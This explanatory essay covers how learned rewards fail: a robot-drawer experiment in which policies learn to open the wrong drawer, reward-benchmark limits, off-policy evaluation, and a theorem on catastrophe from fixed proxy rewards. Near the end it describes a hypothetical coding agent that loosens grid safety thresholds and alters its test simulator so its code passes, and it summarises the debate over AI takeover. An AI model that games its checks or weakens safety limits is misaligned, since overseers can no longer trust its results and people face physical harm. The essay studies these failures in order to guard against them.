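When developers can't check exactly whether a task was done, they usually test a learned reward in two ways. They measure whether the reward model scores successful attempts above failed ones and watch whether the policy's success rate rises during training. In a recent robot experiment, a reward model passed both tests while the robot learned to act on the wrong object.

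### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a middle drawer when the drawer above it was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model that takes the instruction and eight camera frames and outputs a probability of success. The researchers classified the runs using the simulator's records, which Robometer had no access to. They counted a run as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open.

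Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training with different rewards:

| Reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

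The last row is the control. It used the same starting policy, task and algorithm as the other rows, and its small rise in wrong-object failures is within the margin of error. The learned rewards therefore caused the increase in the other rows.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. The starting policy made wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained with the completion signal in 10.0%. Each rate comes from 120 trials. The success rate rose with both rewards, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

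### How the accuracy figure hid the problem

AUROC is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On 512 runs of the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

Those runs included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, most of which made little progress. The overall AUROC is an average of the figures for the two groups, weighted by their size:

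0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

Robometer's scores barely separated successes from wrong-object failures, but that comparison makes up only 17% of the overall figure. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

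The average scores explain why successes and wrong-object failures rose together. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. Under the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces, mild optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it competes with. Wrong-object failures can therefore increase even if the reward model doesn't score the wrong drawer above the right one. If every run had exactly its group's average score, a β of 0.5 would raise successes to 30% and wrong-object failures to 23%, while the other failures would become less common.

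Stronger optimisation favours whichever outcome has the highest scores. In a simpler version of the experiment, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy, some runs concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences. In those runs, wrong-object failures came to dominate and the success rate fell, as in ordinary overoptimisation.

### Comparing scores before training

Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that needs only runs of the untrained policy. Someone labels each run by its outcome, and the reward model scores it. The check flags the reward if wrong-object runs score higher on average than the runs they can replace.

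In the drawer task, a wrong-object run can replace any other run. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy picked a cube by its position, so a stack with the decoy replaced a correct stack. For this task, the table therefore compares decoy stacks with correct stacks only.

| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, competing runs | Flagged? | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
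|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer, another starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

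In two other stacking set-ups, the check predicted no problem, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to 0%. The prediction was right in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and applied the check afterwards in the other two, including the original drawer result. All nine studies come from just two tasks.

The check used at most 512 runs, while a single training run used 5,040. But it only works if somebody already knows which failure to look for and the starting policy fails that way often enough to measure. In the earlier example with three responses, the starting policy gave the flawed one 0.1% of the time, so a sample of 512 would have a 60% chance of missing it. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

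Re-rendering, which appears in two rows of the table, is a way to repair the reward. After each run, a program copies the simulator's state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders the camera frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames, in which the upper drawer has not moved, so opening it earns the robot no reward. In the drawer task, this raised successes by 14.1 points, about as much as the completion signal did. Policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials on the physical robot.

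Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not help either, because successful runs also nudged the other drawers. The repair doesn't require labels, but the simulator must be able to reset individual objects.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers of language models often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. They then examined how well the scores predicted results in actual use.

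The benchmark score predicted the results of best-of-n selection well. With 16 responses per prompt, its correlation with the average result on seven other tests was 0.87 across 113 reward models. It predicted the results of PPO only roughly, based on policies trained with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy did.

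Other benchmarks have also predicted training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks for personal preferences ranked reward models with how the same models ranked by their results with PPO. The rank correlations were 0.37, 0.14 and 0.03.

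In simulated robot tasks, by contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out runs and the performance of the policy trained with it. This is compatible with the drawer result, because accuracy can separate good reward models from bad ones in general and still barely drop when a model has one kind of failure that makes up a small share of the test runs.

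Accuracy predicts PPO results poorly partly because it depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-n also uses only the order, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly is ideal for it. In a plain policy-gradient update, the size of the change also depends on how far a response's score is from the average. Suppose a policy generates two responses equally often. If their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, each is 0.4 from the average. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same, but each is only 0.01 from the average, so the updates are 40 times smaller.

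Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that however accurate a reward model is, training is slow whenever its scores for the policy's likely responses have low variance. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using several reward models, all normalised to the same scale. One ranked every response exactly as the gold reward did, but with smaller gaps between their scores. The gold reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones.

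After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had these correlations with properties of the reward model:

| Property | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores for the starting policy's responses | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the starting policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

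The negative figures are partly due to including the perfectly accurate but slow reward model, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Reward models that were accurate on the standard dataset but less accurate on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. In another test of four public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking can suit every developer.

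Accuracy measures also treat all mistakes as equally bad, although some do no harm and some even help (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*). Suppose a policy writes the best response 1% of the time and a mediocre one 20% of the time. Their gold rewards are 1 and 0.8, and every other response gets −1, so the average reward is −0.62. In the paper's simplified model, the upward push on a response is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average), which is 0.016 for the best response and 0.28 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves to the mediocre response first and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would avoid this delay.

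Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a measure less strict than ordinary accuracy. It ignores a ranking mistake if all the worse responses score below the policy's average (the same average used in the drawer check), since training is unlikely to make such responses more common. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

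### Estimating a return without running the policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's average return from runs recorded under another policy. Hospitals need such estimates because they can't test a value function by running an untested treatment policy many times.

Importance sampling, the oldest approach, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. With π for the new policy and b for the behaviour policy, the weight of a run is a product over all its steps:

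weight = π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/b(a₂ | s₂) × …

The average of return times weight is then correct in expectation, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. But because each weight is a product over steps, the weights vary enormously on long tasks. Suppose that each step offers two actions, which the behaviour policy picks equally often and the new policy picks 90% and 10% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2, so the mean square of the weights grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. After 10 steps it is about 140, so roughly 140 recorded runs carry as much information as one run of the new policy. With 50 steps, about 55 billion recorded runs are needed to match one run of the new policy.

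Making fewer decisions slows this growth. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, 2017) does this with policies that choose among multi-step routines instead of single actions. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product by weighting individual state-action pairs by the visit ratio that defines concentrability, but this ratio has to be learned from the data. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods of this kind have performed poorly on high-dimensional tasks unless the behaviour policy was a noisy version of the new one.

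Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by learning a Q-function for the new policy. It works like fitted Q-iteration, but the target uses the action that the new policy would take, so there is no maximum over noisy estimates:

target = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

After many rounds, the estimated return is the average Q-value at the starting states. The variance no longer multiplies at every step, but errors in the targets still accumulate on long tasks, and extrapolation error remains. The estimate can therefore be wrong for the same reasons as the value function being tested.

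An engineer can also learn a model of the environment and run the new policy in it, but small errors in each predicted step compound over many steps. Goli and colleagues reduce the number of successive predictions by generating several steps at once and joining the segments end to end.

*Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes the three measures used in DOPE, the standard benchmark for these methods. Absolute error is the gap between the estimated and the true return. Rank correlation measures whether the estimates put several policies in the right order. Regret is the gap in true return between the best policy and the policy with the highest estimate. An estimator that overestimates every policy's return by 20 has a large absolute error but no regret, so it can still be useful for choosing between policies, though it would be useless for deciding whether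 the chosen policy is safe enough to run.

Goli and colleagues report that their method achieved substantially better squared error, rank correlation and regret than earlier methods on standard simulated control tasks. They describe those earlier methods as ineffective on tasks that are both long and high-dimensional. Measuring these errors requires running every policy in a simulator.

The problem is harder for language-model agents because a single action may be a long piece of text, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Even if two models were so similar that each token increased the mean square of the weights by only 5%, 1,000 tokens would multiply it by about 10²¹. The logs may also come from an unknown mixture of models and prompts, in which case nobody can calculate b. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu,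 Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model to simulate the environment's responses and let the new agent act in it, one turn at a time. They report accurate rankings of agents on several tasks, but errors can still carry over from one turn to the next.

### Choosing between Q-functions with recorded data

Engineers cannot pick the most accurate of several trained Q-functions by measuring their errors on held-out data, as they could with image classifiers, because the recorded steps do not contain the true long-run return of the policy being evaluated.

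Suppose that a state leads with equal probability to X, worth 1, or to Y, worth 0, and ignore discounting. Candidate A has the correct values and candidate B does not:

| | First state | X | Y | Average squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Candidate B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

TD error is already unreliable on long tasks, and selecting by it here gives the wrong candidate because the randomness of the next state adds to A's error.

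van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, propose a test in which this randomness averages out. For each recorded step, they multiply a candidate's TD error by the difference between its value and another candidate's, and then average the products. In the example, A differs from B only at X and Y, where A's TD errors are 0, so its average is 0. B's errors at X and Y line up with its differences from A, and its average has a size of 0.031. The test therefore picks A. With more than two candidates, each one gets the score of its worst comparison, after a penalty for large differences.

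This works because the difference between a wrong candidate and a nearly correct one is close to the wrong candidate's actual error. The guarantee is relative to the best candidate, so the test still picks one even if all of them are badly wrong. The simpler version also requires a condition on how the policy's state visits relate to the data. A second version drops this condition but requires estimates of the same visit ratios that are hard to learn in high dimensions.

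### Disagreement as a warning

Pessimistic methods treat disagreement between several critics or reward models as a sign that their estimates are unreliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show which errors this can reveal. In a simple version of their analysis, each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. Then:

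error variance of the average score = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J

The shared variance does not appear in the second formula. With five judges, a panel can disagree a lot and be fairly accurate, or agree closely and be wrong:

| Shared variance | Own variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
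| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The judges in the second row's panel disagree a tenth as much as those in the other panel, but their panel's error variance is five times as large. Adding judges does little to reduce an error they share. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this. If every judge overrates a response by 3, the scores are exactly the same as if the response really were better by 3 and the judges had made no shared error.

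In the drawer experiment, two different models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, both gave wrong-object failures nearly the same average score as successes (0.61 against 0.64 for Robometer, and 0.95 against 0.95 for RoboReward-8B). An ensemble of the two would probably not have detected that the wrong drawer was used.

Ensembles help more when their networks make different mistakes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that, in a small environment, single reward networks gave falsely high rewards to states outside their training data. New agents trained on those rewards failed, but using an ensemble of five networks eliminated the failures. For language models, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, though even separately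 pretrained models shared some errors. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual error.

Finding a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or an exact check on some of the responses. But if engineers subtract a single noisy outside measure of quality from every judge's score, its noise enters all the estimated errors and can look like a mistake the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, because noise in only one of them does not affect the covariance between the two sets of estimates. A program that checks answers and a separate judge model might qualify. Two closely related language models are much riskier because they may make the same mistakes.

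## What do these limits mean for agents in open-ended environments?

An environment is open-ended if nobody can list its states and tasks in advance. The eight-cube task had about 10¹⁶ arrangements, but 16 coordinates could describe any of them. No such set of coordinates exists for the clothes that customers bring to a laundromat, or for the requests that people make of an assistant with internet access. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence invited outside developers to fine-tune its robot models on their own data and run them on their own machines (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*). Those models will be used with objects and tasks that the company's engineers have never seen.

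Several assumptions from the earlier theory and experiments fail in open-ended environments. Coverage guarantees compare the states a policy visits with those in a fixed dataset. If a new kind of object leads the policy to states missing from the data, the concentrability coefficient becomes infinite. The horizon is also unknown. Engineers choose γ, the length of n-step returns and the range of a critic's bins to suit the longest task they expect, so a longer task can make all of these choices wrong. The reward may also change. If a shop manager wants the shelves arranged differently, a robot's value function trained for the old arrangement gives the wrong values, even though the shop and the robot are the same.

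### Learned parts and exact parts

How much damage these failures do depends on which parts of a system come from learning and which are exact:

| System | What it learns | What judges success | Can it gather more data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment policy | Value of each dose | Recorded survival | No |
| Espresso and laundry robots | Policy and value function | People | Yes, in rounds |
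| Tea-making and restocking robots | Policy, value function and Q-function | People | Yes, continuously |
| Fleet of 96 packaging robots | Policy | People | Yes, continuously |
| SIMA 2, a game player | Policy | A language model | Yes |
| AlphaProof, a theorem prover | Policy and value function | A proof checker | Yes |

Komorowski and colleagues (2018) describe the policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. They divided the records of about 17,000 patients into four-hour steps and grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states. For each state, they learned the value of 25 dose combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own treatment, and mortality was lowest among patients whose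 doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

Survival can be measured exactly, but nobody observed how many patients would survive under the new policy, so that number has to be estimated. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman et al., 2018) warns that such estimates can rest on very few patients. Suppose doctors gave the recommended dose at 60% of steps, independently each time. Only about one patient in 10,000 would then have received the recommended dose at all 18 steps over three days, or about two of the 17,000 patients.

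Hidden differences between patients are also a problem. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and if the records omit what a doctor noticed at the bedside, large doses will look harmful. The patients whose treatment matched the policy may have been easier to treat. Komorowski and colleagues called for clinical trials before anyone relied on the policy, and a trial is the only one of these checks that does not depend on the old data.

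### Robots that keep gathering data

Robot developers can avoid some of the hardest estimation problems by collecting new runs. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. They started from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their method, Recap, alternates between running the robot and retraining on all the data recorded so far. People mark each run as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot.

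Recap trains its value function on Monte Carlo estimates instead of bootstrapped ones. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large fixed penalty for failure. In a successful run, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage of the actions in between is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If the later prediction were 120 steps, the advantage would be −30.

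A value function can expose a mistake long before its consequences appear. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a robot fails to insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it grasped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. If the estimated value drops at the grasp, it correctly identifies the grasp as the mistake.

The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, each labeled as having a positive or negative advantage. When the robot runs, engineers supply the positive label. The policy never searches for the action with the highest value, so it is unlikely to exploit errors in the value estimates for actions nobody tried. Amin and colleagues also avoided amplifying the label's effect too strongly, because that can push actions to the extremes of their range.

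With data from the robots' own runs, the number of successful tasks per hour more than doubled for espresso and varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. In one demonstration, a robot made espresso for 13 hours. In a stricter test, which required a shirt's collar to face up, the policy succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 runs, without human corrections.

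Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of value function is less powerful than an off-policy Q-function, but they found it simple and highly reliable. The system still depends on people to label runs, intervene and reset the scene. Exploration is limited because the robot finds new solutions only through random variation in its actions or through human corrections.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the Q-function but added safeguards. They trained one policy for 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. As in implicit Q-learning, the targets use only the values of recorded actions. The method takes a high quantile of those values, or a lower one where they are widely spread. It also uses the smaller of two critics' estimates and a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

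On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes each, the same method scored 0.79 with the fixed dataset alone. It scored 0.91 after four more hours of training, during which the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of data. Imitation of human demonstrations scored 0.68, and the researchers' own version of Recap scored 0.77. These scores are averages over the parts of each task, with half marks for a minor imperfection or a single retry, so they overstate how often a whole task goes right. If each of seven parts had an independent 91% chance of success, the robot would complete all seven 52% of the time.

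Long targets stopped helping once the robots were gathering data. Wang and colleagues used ten-chunk targets for the long tasks offline but switched to one-chunk targets online. They suspect the longer stretches mixed the policy's actions with human corrections, so the rewards did not come from any single policy.

A larger fleet did well without a learned value function guiding its updates. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots imitated their own successful runs. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure and looked for similar stretches in successful runs. It then trained more often on the ten or so closest matches. Operators labelled each run and reset the scene, but gave no further demonstrations. Success rates on five tasks reached 93.3% to 99.2% on two robots that had not contributed training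 data. Failures in packaging phones fell from 25 in 120 trials to two.

This method can only repeat what some robot has already done successfully, much as pessimistic offline methods cannot find a good action that nobody took. But it does not need to estimate how good an untried action would be, and new successes add to the actions it can copy.

Robots in commercial use also rely on people. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes robots that pack customers' orders in warehouses, one of which completed a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. Remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck, and their corrections become training data. Adding a laundry company's own data to the model's pretraining halved the number of interventions per load there. These models learned by imitation, so their results are evidence for gathering local data but not for learned value functions.

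Some unfamiliar tasks don't require new data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a later model could use new kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a robot for which no laundry data existed. Such results show that a policy can recombine skills, but an engineer can't use them to predict which new task will fail.

### When a model or a proof checker is the judge

People cannot label every attempt if an agent practises millions of times. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. The agent first learned from human demonstrations, then practised on tasks set by the language model Gemini, which also estimated a reward for each attempt. It improved on tasks it had previously failed, including some in newly generated worlds, but very long tasks remained difficult.

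Gemini can score tasks that have no scoring program, but its mistakes enter the training data. If it scored a wrong object almost as highly as the right one, as the reward model in the robot drawer study did, practice could reinforce the mistake. The agent acts only inside games, so its mistakes do no physical harm.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, has an exact verifier. *Olympiad-level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes a network that proposes proof steps and estimates how much work remains. A tree search uses both to look for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If this value estimate is wrong, the search may spend hours on a hopeless approach or abandon a good one, but Lean still rejects invalid proofs.

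At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth, for a combined score at silver-medal level. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them for days. It could gather data close to each new task because Lean, the proof checker, can score any variant without human help. However, Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. Experts had translated the olympiad problems by hand, and if they had mistranslated one, AlphaProof could have proved the wrong theorem and Lean would still have accepted the proof.

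A value function can be inaccurate even when outcomes are scored exactly. Go has exact rules, but KataGo still gave wrong value estimates for positions with looped groups. In mathematics, such an error usually leads at worst to a missing proof, but a robot that acts on a bad estimate may drop a cup before the run has been scored.

### Rewards that transfer to new settings

Some researchers try to make the reward itself carry over to new situations. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Its reward function was not trained on modelling clay, so it may give clay an arbitrary score. Comparing images doesn't help much, because a scrubbing brush looks more like a paintbrush than clay does. Comparing words has a similar problem, because it matches "paintbrush" with "toothbrush".

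GIFT asks a language model to compare the demonstrations with other behaviour and state the person's intent, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it serves that intent. If it does, the program treats the object as its counterpart from training, and otherwise as a distractor. The old reward function R then scores the translated run:

new reward(run) = R(translated run)

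Amin, Dennler and Bobu tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, by asking which of two runs a person would prefer. GIFT's win rate was 20% higher than the next best method's on the two harder tasks and 7% higher on the two easier ones. In tests on a physical robot arm, packing the clay and storing a phone among valuables also received the highest scores.

A demonstration with one paintbrush could reflect several intents, though. Clay belongs with "art supplies" but not with "painting supplies", and the language model may choose the wrong level of generality. The program was given the names of objects and did not have to recognise them, and it has no way to decline when it is unsure. Amin, Dennler and Bobu derived a bound on the error that the translation adds, but the bound assumes that objects judged similar have similar rewards. They tested the new reward by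 comparing existing runs or choosing among a few candidates. They did not train a policy to maximise it, which is when overoptimisation usually appears.

Another approach keeps the knowledge of what actions lead to and replaces only the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. The Q-value is then the same weighted sum of the expected future totals of those features, with discounting:

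Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

The totals ψ do not depend on the weights w. Suppose a fast way to restock a shelf places three items and knocks over one, while a careful way places two and knocks over none. If each placed item adds 1 and each fallen item subtracts 0.5, the fast way scores higher, 2.5 to 2. If each fallen item subtracts 2 instead, the careful way scores higher, 2 to 1, and the robot can work this out without any new practice.

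*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews similar experiments. One method, VISR, learns features and skills without task reward, then infers the weights for a new task after a brief exposure to its reward. In other experiments, exploration policies from earlier tasks helped with later ones on average, but the benefit varied between pairs of tasks. The formula also fails if the new reward depends on something the features leave out, such as whether the items on the shelf have expired.

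### When could a fixed reward lead to catastrophe?

The failures so far have mostly been wasted effort, dropped objects or poor text. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what would happen if an agent became extremely good at maximising an imperfect reward. They call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

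In the model, a designer has true preferences r* over outcomes, with values between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the exact probability of each outcome under each policy and selects the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† that lies between two baselines, V₀ and V̄. V₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. V̄ is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward unrelated to those preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They intend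 the model for cases where V̄ is close to 0 and V₀ is well above it.

Their main theorem gives the least information about r* that the proxy must contain to keep the agent at or above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated reward. The KL term is the KL divergence between flips of two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers in brackets. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the largest of these averages.

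1/p comes from a simple case in which all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups. The agent can reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group, so a safe proxy must rank a good outcome first in most groups. The designer can't use information about one group to learn about the others.

Suppose that V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a billion. The KL term is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least four billion comparisons, about 13,000 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used.

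Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, up to billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes. But by their interpretation, the KL term grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not the number needed to describe it. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits. Language models also learn about human preferences from ordinary text, and a trillion tokens of it takes up several terabytes. Whether the requirement can be met therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how small p is, and nobody has measured either.

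### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that knows one outcome is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. Learned reward models do generalise, though imperfectly, so Marklund and colleagues proved a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters. The reward is the same throughout a cluster but independent between clusters, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster.

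They argue that this p stays tiny if all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable in the same environments. But if a cluster contains a million outcomes, and each is attainable with an independent chance of one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, so 1/p falls from a million to 1.6. A broad cluster such as "the power grid keeps running normally" might be attainable in almost every environment.

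The result also requires that what the agent can attain is unrelated to what the designer wants, that the proxy never changes, and that the agent maximises it perfectly. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical coding agent for an energy company. Its reward is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout. The company could correct either fault once somebody noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to exclude them all beforehand.

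A weaker agent can be useful with the same kind of proxy. Marklund and colleagues proved that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better expected result than V₀, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The limited agent starts by choosing uniformly at random among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point, as in language-model training. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength of optimisation or to estimate the gain.

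The robot systems violate several of the assumptions behind the catastrophe result. People judge new runs after each change to the policy, so information about their preferences keeps arriving. The policies stay close to recorded actions and are far from perfect maximisers. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities and continuing to learn what people want as remedies, but they note that limiting capabilities also reduces the agent's value.

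These safeguards have worked for current robots in kitchens, shops and warehouses, where a person can see whether the task went well and reset the scene. That success is weak evidence that they would work for an agent that could cause irreversible harm before anyone judged the run, or whose results people could not judge. Proof checkers remove the need for people to judge results, but most tasks in an open-ended environment have no equivalent check.

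### Where experts disagree

Marklund and colleagues describe considerable disagreement about how likely catastrophe is, and say that most known examples of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a reward) are benign. Their own claim applies only to a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that an AI takeover is a substantial risk. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals people can measure than goals they care about, and that this gap could lead to a slow catastrophe.

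In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They note that developers can inspect and adjust every weight in a network and test it in as many simulated situations as they like, which nobody can do with a person. They also expect models to learn human values early, because those values appear throughout the training data. But the coverage results limit how much testing can reassure us, since developers can only simulate situations that they think of or their tools generate.

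Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected to the scenario in a 2019 online debate because he thought it implausible that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would give it a foolish objective and no safeguards. The drawer study weakens his point about objectives, because the objective there looked sensible. It does not refute his point about safeguards, since the researchers found and fixed the fault.

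Researchers also disagree about whether a trained system pursues its reward at all. Developers usually fix a network's weights after training and then deploy it, and this network need not calculate or maximise any reward when it acts. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but note that some researchers worry it may behave as if it were maximising a reward. Their theorem covers agents that explicitly maximise a proxy, and they leave open when a system with fixed weights would be safe.
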